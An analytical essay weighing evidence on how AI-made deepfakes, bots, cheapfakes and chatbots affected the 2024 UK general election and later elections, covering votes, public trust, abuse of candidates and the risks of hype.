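The May forecast, as Horton summarised it, focused more on what people would fake than on who would do it. CETaS later wrote in The Strategist that most of the viral misleading AI content in the campaign came from members of the public. Many said they were joking or trolling, while others may have wanted to help their party.

McLoughlin judged that citizens and unofficial campaigners used AI mostly for satire, memes and pictures supporting their candidates. Much of this material was harmless. Popular videos showed Farage, Sunak and Starmer playing Minecraft together, and it's hard to imagine many people believing them. But a joke could still mislead people once it spread beyond its original audience, and Carter reports that CETaS was worried about realistic parodies containing false claims about the election.

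CETaS also concluded that generative AI had mattered less than older kinds of automation. Most of the bot activity it reviewed was astroturfing, in which many automated accounts post comments to make a candidate or policy look popular. A few of the bots shared AI-made material, but the tactic also works with copied text.

Bots were often difficult to tell apart from real people. Many accounts filled the comments under political videos with "Vote Reform UK". Margetts thought most of the evidence of bots pointed towards Reform, but she wasn't sure that AI had generated their posts. Spring investigated several suspected bots and found real people behind them. Other accounts still looked suspicious, and Reform told her it had reported fake accounts with no link to the party.

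The deepfakes had a small audience compared with ordinary social media activity. Margetts cites a claim by the campaign group Global Witness that ten accounts spread 60,000 posts containing hate speech, disinformation and conspiracy theories, which were viewed 150 million times during the election. That averages only 2,500 views per post, but the total is about 150 times the audience of the fake Streeting audio.

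People also misled voters with very simple edits, which fact-checkers call "cheapfakes". A technical fault delayed a question about public finances to Rachel Reeves, Labour's shadow chancellor, and a video of her pausing for several seconds made it look as if she had no answer. Someone combined two photographs so that Sunak appeared to stand under a Morrisons supermarket sign reading "moron", and captions on some posts suggested that many people thought the picture was real.

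Users could manipulate the notes that volunteers attach to misleading posts on X. Full Fact cites an April 2026 investigation which found that five users worked together during the campaign to remove these notes from accounts linked to the Conservatives.

AI was useful to some people during the campaign. Full Fact ran 136 million words of articles, transcripts and social media posts through its AI tools, which helped its staff decide which claims to check first. Climate campaigners made a clearly labelled deepfake to complain that the election debates were ignoring the environment. In Brighton and Hove, a candidate campaigned through a chatbot called AI Steve, which recorded the public's questions and, with help from volunteers, turned them into policy proposals. McLoughlin judged that AI Steve drew more interest from the media than from voters.

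## Was it right about votes and public trust, then and since?

CETaS expected AI to have little effect on the result in July 2024 and a larger one on public trust. The forecast was almost certainly right that AI wouldn't decide the election. Labour had led the polls since long before the campaign, and 16 viral fakes could hardly explain its majority of more than 170 seats. It is much harder to say whether AI changed a smaller number of votes or damaged trust at all.

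### Votes

In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told MPs that there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. His two main reasons were that these falsehoods were rare compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message.

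The small volume of clips is the better reason, since a clip can't persuade people who never see it. But that was the volume in 2024, and it will stop being reassuring if it grows.

The evidence that audiences already agreed is weaker. Some of it comes from data CETaS commissioned on the spread of three well-known deepfakes in the American election of November 2024. One was a parody video of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. The ten most influential users who shared it were all prominent figures with right-leaning views, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary of the CETaS research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. That describes the people who spread the video, but not everyone who watched it. A fake can also affect a result by making people who already agree with it angry enough to vote when they would otherwise have stayed at home.

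Researchers also lacked the data to look for small effects. In *Lessons Learned*, Stockwell (2025) called for better access to social media platforms' data. The Electoral Commission noted that Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to track likes and shares.

Opinion polls can't fill this gap. In its May briefing, CETaS looked for AI's effects in earlier elections by comparing the results with the polls. The same comparison for Britain's July election would have shown a large discrepancy. On average, the final polls gave Labour about 39% of the vote in Great Britain, and it got about 35%, a difference of more than a million votes out of nearly 29 million.

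The polls overstated Labour's support, which is the error we would expect if anti-Labour fakes had swayed voters. But they had also done so in 1992 and 2015, before generative AI was available. Polls can miss for ordinary reasons, such as unrepresentative samples or supporters who stay at home because their party seems certain to win. An error of this size could easily include an AI effect worth 100,000 votes, but it would look much the same without one.

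Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left clearer traces, for example in the polls. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones. That seems right, though the British polling error suggests a "subtle" effect could still be quite large.

### Ilford North

Wes Streeting held his seat of Ilford North by only 528 votes, about one percentage point, over Leanne Mohamad, an independent who campaigned on Gaza. The fake audio of him swearing about Gaza had begun to spread hours before the polls opened. McLoughlin noted that Streeting's support had fallen by 20.7 points since 2019, partly because of Gaza, and thought the clip's impact deserved further study.

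Streeting kept his seat. The clip may have reduced his majority, but there is no good way to show this or rule it out.

Streeting would have lost Ilford North if 265 of his voters had switched to Mohamad. The clip had more than a million views by 8 July. Spread evenly across the 650 constituencies, that is about 1,500 views in each, so roughly one listener in six would have had to switch, which sounds implausible. Ilford North probably had more views than average, though, because people there had more reason than most to listen. But many of the views may have come after the polls closed, and the voters most upset about Gaza had probably abandoned Streeting already. Nobody seems to have surveyed local voters about what they heard and when.

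### What the surveys measured

CETaS's evidence of confusion came largely from comment sections. In May 2026 Stockwell told MPs that people had asked under political posts how they could know whether something was a deepfake, and that some were unsure even after others had debunked it (Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). These comments show that some people were confused, but a person who asks whether a video is real may just be careful, and people who comment on political posts aren't typical voters.

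Surveys reach more typical voters. For Ofcom's *UK General Election news and opinion-formation survey 2024* (2024), YouGov questioned about 2,000 adults in each of four waves, three before the result and one the week after. In the combined results, 27% thought they had encountered a deepfake in the past week, 46% didn't know whether they had, and 57% were quite or very concerned about the impact of deepfakes during the campaign.

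The think tank Demos commissioned a similar poll before the local and devolved elections of May 2026. Opinium surveyed 2,005 UK adults online (*AI, elections and online misinformation*, 2026). Cooke (2026) reported that 30% had seen a political deepfake in the previous month, or around 16.5 million people if the sample was representative.

The table compares these figures with those from the Turing Institute survey by Sippy and colleagues.

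| Survey | Dates | What people said they had seen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sippy and colleagues | 31 May to 5 June 2024 | Particular political deepfakes that had really circulated | 5.7% |
| Sippy and colleagues | 31 May to 5 June 2024 | A political deepfake of any kind | 34% |
| Ofcom | 19 June to 11 July 2024 | A deepfake in the past week, including AI-written text | 27% |
| Opinium | 30 April to 6 May 2026 | AI-made video, audio or images of a politician or candidate in the past month | 30% |

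Most of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions. Ofcom told people that a deepfake was any audio, image, video or text created using AI tools, so someone who had read a harmless chatbot post could truthfully say yes. To be counted in the 5.7%, a person had to remember a particular clip from its description.

The rise from Ofcom's 27% to 30% in the Demos poll isn't evidence of growth, because the two surveys asked different questions. Demos asked about a month instead of a week, which should raise the figure, but left out text and non-political material, which should lower it. Donald Trump was the politician people most often reported seeing in deepfakes in 2026, so the reported deepfakes weren't limited to candidates in British elections.

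Stockwell told MPs that about 6% of voters could recall a specific political deepfake from the 2024 campaign. But the Turing survey ended a month before the vote, so it couldn't have covered the Streeting audio. Ofcom's later survey waves could have covered it, and Ofcom found minimal differences between its four waves. But a million listeners would be less than 2% of UK adults, and each wave had a margin of error of about two points, so even the campaign's most popular new fake would have had an audience too small to detect.

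These surveys measured what people remembered and how much they worried, not whether AI had reduced their trust. To find that out, researchers would have to measure people's trust before and after they saw AI fakes, and compare them with similar people who hadn't seen any.

A YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026 came closer. It found that 80% of adults were concerned about political misinformation, and 48% of those concerned said it had affected their trust in institutions over the past year, according to Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’*. That is about 38% of all adults. But the question covered every kind of political misinformation, and people often misjudge why their own opinions changed.

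Trust in British politicians has fallen. Margetts cites a finding that 58% of people "almost never" trust politicians of any party to tell the truth in a tight corner, up 19 points from 2020. But those years included the Partygate scandal and Liz Truss's brief government, and distrust could easily have risen without AI. As an example from the campaign, Margetts gives Sunak's claims about Labour's tax plans, which circulated widely even after Treasury officials had refuted them.

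The best direct evidence for CETaS's fear is a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe. After seeing deepfakes, people found all types of media less credible, even when the researchers had told them the content was fake. So deepfakes can lower trust, but one small experiment can't show how much trust British voters lost, if any.

### Abuse

CETaS had also warned that AI would fuel abuse of candidates. According to The Strategist, it later saw spikes in online harassment of the people the fakes targeted. This is better evidence than a general rise in abuse would be, because it links the harassment to particular fakes.

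Among candidates who answered the Electoral Commission's survey after the election, 55% reported some kind of problem with harassment, intimidation or abuse, and 23% had avoided social media at least once because they feared it. Female candidates reported fabricated sexual content, including deepfake pornography. One candidate said that a stranger had punched them in a pub because of false information online. The Commission doesn't say how much of the abuse involved AI, and people can threaten candidates without it. But the survey shows that abuse changes how candidates campaign, so AI could harm an election by adding to that abuse, even if no voter believed the fakes.

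### Can the warnings do harm?

Margetts thought the most worrying evidence of an AI effect came "more from AI-hype than AI itself". She pointed to the Turing survey, in which many people worried about deepfakes but few recalled the ones it described. This doesn't prove that hype caused the worry, because people can sensibly worry about a threat they haven't experienced.

Simon and Altay say that people who hear often enough that AI can manipulate elections may doubt an honest result or decide that voting is pointless, and that the danger is greatest when the result is close. They cite an American study in which people who consumed more news about AI were more concerned about its role in election misinformation, but people who were already worried may have looked for more news about AI.

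They also concede that alarmist stories probably have a small effect compared with the other causes of the long decline in trust, and that the warnings may have done some good by making people vigilant. If so, a successful warning would look exaggerated afterwards because people had acted on it.

The rumour about Mark Matlock is the clearest British example of harm caused by suspicion of AI fakery. Matlock stood for Reform UK in Clapham and Brixton Hill, a safe Labour seat. He was a real person, but his picture looked AI-generated, and people online claimed that he didn't exist. He received abuse because of the rumour. Stockwell blamed "persistent overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI threats for creating an environment where such theories could thrive.

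Stockwell's explanation is only partly convincing. Matlock's campaign website showed a visibly AI-generated picture of him, which McLoughlin says a post blamed on a lack of photographers. Voters who noticed that the picture was AI-generated were wrong to conclude that Matlock wasn't a real person. But they might have been suspicious even if no institute had warned them about AI, and the party could have prevented the rumour by using an ordinary photograph.

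Gilbert + Tobin's summary describes a similar case in America, a false claim that President Joe Biden's televised address about withdrawing from the race was fake because his skin colour looked unnatural. News coverage also helped to spread fakes. An AI-altered image showed a Secret Service agent smiling during an attempt to assassinate Trump, and the ten most influential users who amplified it included three news providers and a fact-checking organisation. These four organisations clearly said the image was fake, but they still brought it to more people.

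CETaS argues that both complacency and hype are dangerous. Babuta said that malicious content and the fear of interference "can be equally damaging to democracy", and Stockwell warned against "too much negative speculation" about AI. Nobody has measured the two harms well enough to call them equal, but CETaS was right to take both seriously. Some warnings also carry much less risk than others. Telling voters where to check their polling station is safer than telling them that democracy is in danger, because it gives them something to do and helps them even if no fake ever appears.

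### Elections since July 2024

CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the American election than in elections earlier in 2024. Examples included fabricated endorsements of Trump by Taylor Swift and Martin Luther King. CETaS had listed fake endorsements among the threats to the British election, but nobody reported one there.

CETaS again found no measurable effect on the result. In one survey, 48% of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate, but this is weak evidence that the deepfakes changed votes. Simon and Altay note in *Generative AI and elections* that studies find much larger effects when they ask people how persuasive a message is than when they measure changes in attitudes, partly because people give higher ratings to messages they agree with.

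The British campaign also had no false claims that a candidate had withdrawn, but a deepfake spread one about Catherine Connolly three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025. She won by a landslide, so it clearly didn't decide the result, but CETaS had been right to expect this kind of fake.

In November 2025, Stockwell reported that more sophisticated disinformation was making debunking harder, and that some political parties were making the misuse of AI worse. He also described people poisoning chatbots by planting false material in the data the chatbots draw on, so that the chatbots repeat it.

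Chatbots can mislead voters even when nobody intends it. Demos tested five AI services on questions about the 2026 elections and found factual errors in 34.1% of the answers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. The errors included the wrong election date, wrong information about voter ID and a candidate who didn't exist. CETaS had expected false voting information to come from people trying to deceive, but a voter who turns up on the wrong day loses their vote whether or not the error was deliberate.

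The Electoral Commission had already found chatbots producing misinformation during the 2024 campaign. It mentioned this while discussing false claims about how elections work, but gave no examples. This makes the lack of reported cases of false voting information in 2024 a little less reassuring.

By 2026, British politicians and researchers worried less about a single devastating fake and more about a flood of AI-made content. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections* cites research by the non-profit Reset Tech, which found more than 150 YouTube channels promoting anti-Labour narratives. The channels had published over 56,000 videos and drawn almost 1.2 billion views in 2025. PoliticsHome doesn't say how many of the videos used AI, and they averaged only about 21,000 views each, but together they drew far more views than any fake in the 2024 campaign.

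Spring told MPs about a related genre of video, "decline porn", which makes British cities look more run-down than they are, often with AI. Several people told her that such videos had affected how they voted in the 2026 local elections. She also found commenters who knew a video was AI-made but said they agreed with it anyway. An "AI-generated" label wouldn't change those commenters' minds, although the videos may only have confirmed what they already thought.

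Stockwell told MPs that the Electoral Commission's detection pilot had analysed 900,000 posts and found ten concerning examples, or one in 90,000. This can be true even if 30% of adults had seen a political deepfake, because the Commission was looking for content that could damage the election, and much political AI content is satire. But we don't know how it chose the posts, so we can't tell how common dangerous fakes were across social media. Ordinary misleading claims also continued. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) criticised parties for too often using cherrypicked or unreliable data in their leaflets.

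### Persuasion by chatbot

Unlike a deepfake, which delivers a single false message, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Simon and Altay cite growing evidence that conversations with chatbots can change people's opinions. In separate studies, these conversations reduced prejudice towards undocumented immigrants and belief in conspiracy theories. But chatbots weren't necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, and reaching a large audience with them cost more than ordinary campaigning. Researchers also paid people to take part in the experiments, whereas in a campaign most people could close the chat window.

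Chatbots may also be less persuasive when they argue for something false. One chatbot that was very good at talking people out of false conspiracy theories didn't reduce their belief in true ones. A dishonest campaigner could partly get around this by having a chatbot mislead people with selected facts.

Votes are harder to change than opinions on a single topic. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. A chatbot could therefore be several times as persuasive as a canvasser and still change very few votes.

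Many small doses of persuasion may not add up to a large effect. Simon and Altay cite an experiment that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months. The adverts had only small effects on turnout.

This is some evidence against the fear that a steady stream of AI content will swing elections, although adverts differ from a feed full of emotional videos and from a chatbot that argues back.

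A small effect could still matter in a seat as close as Ilford North. But anyone trying to produce one secretly would need to control a chatbot that many local voters used and keep people from noticing its bias.
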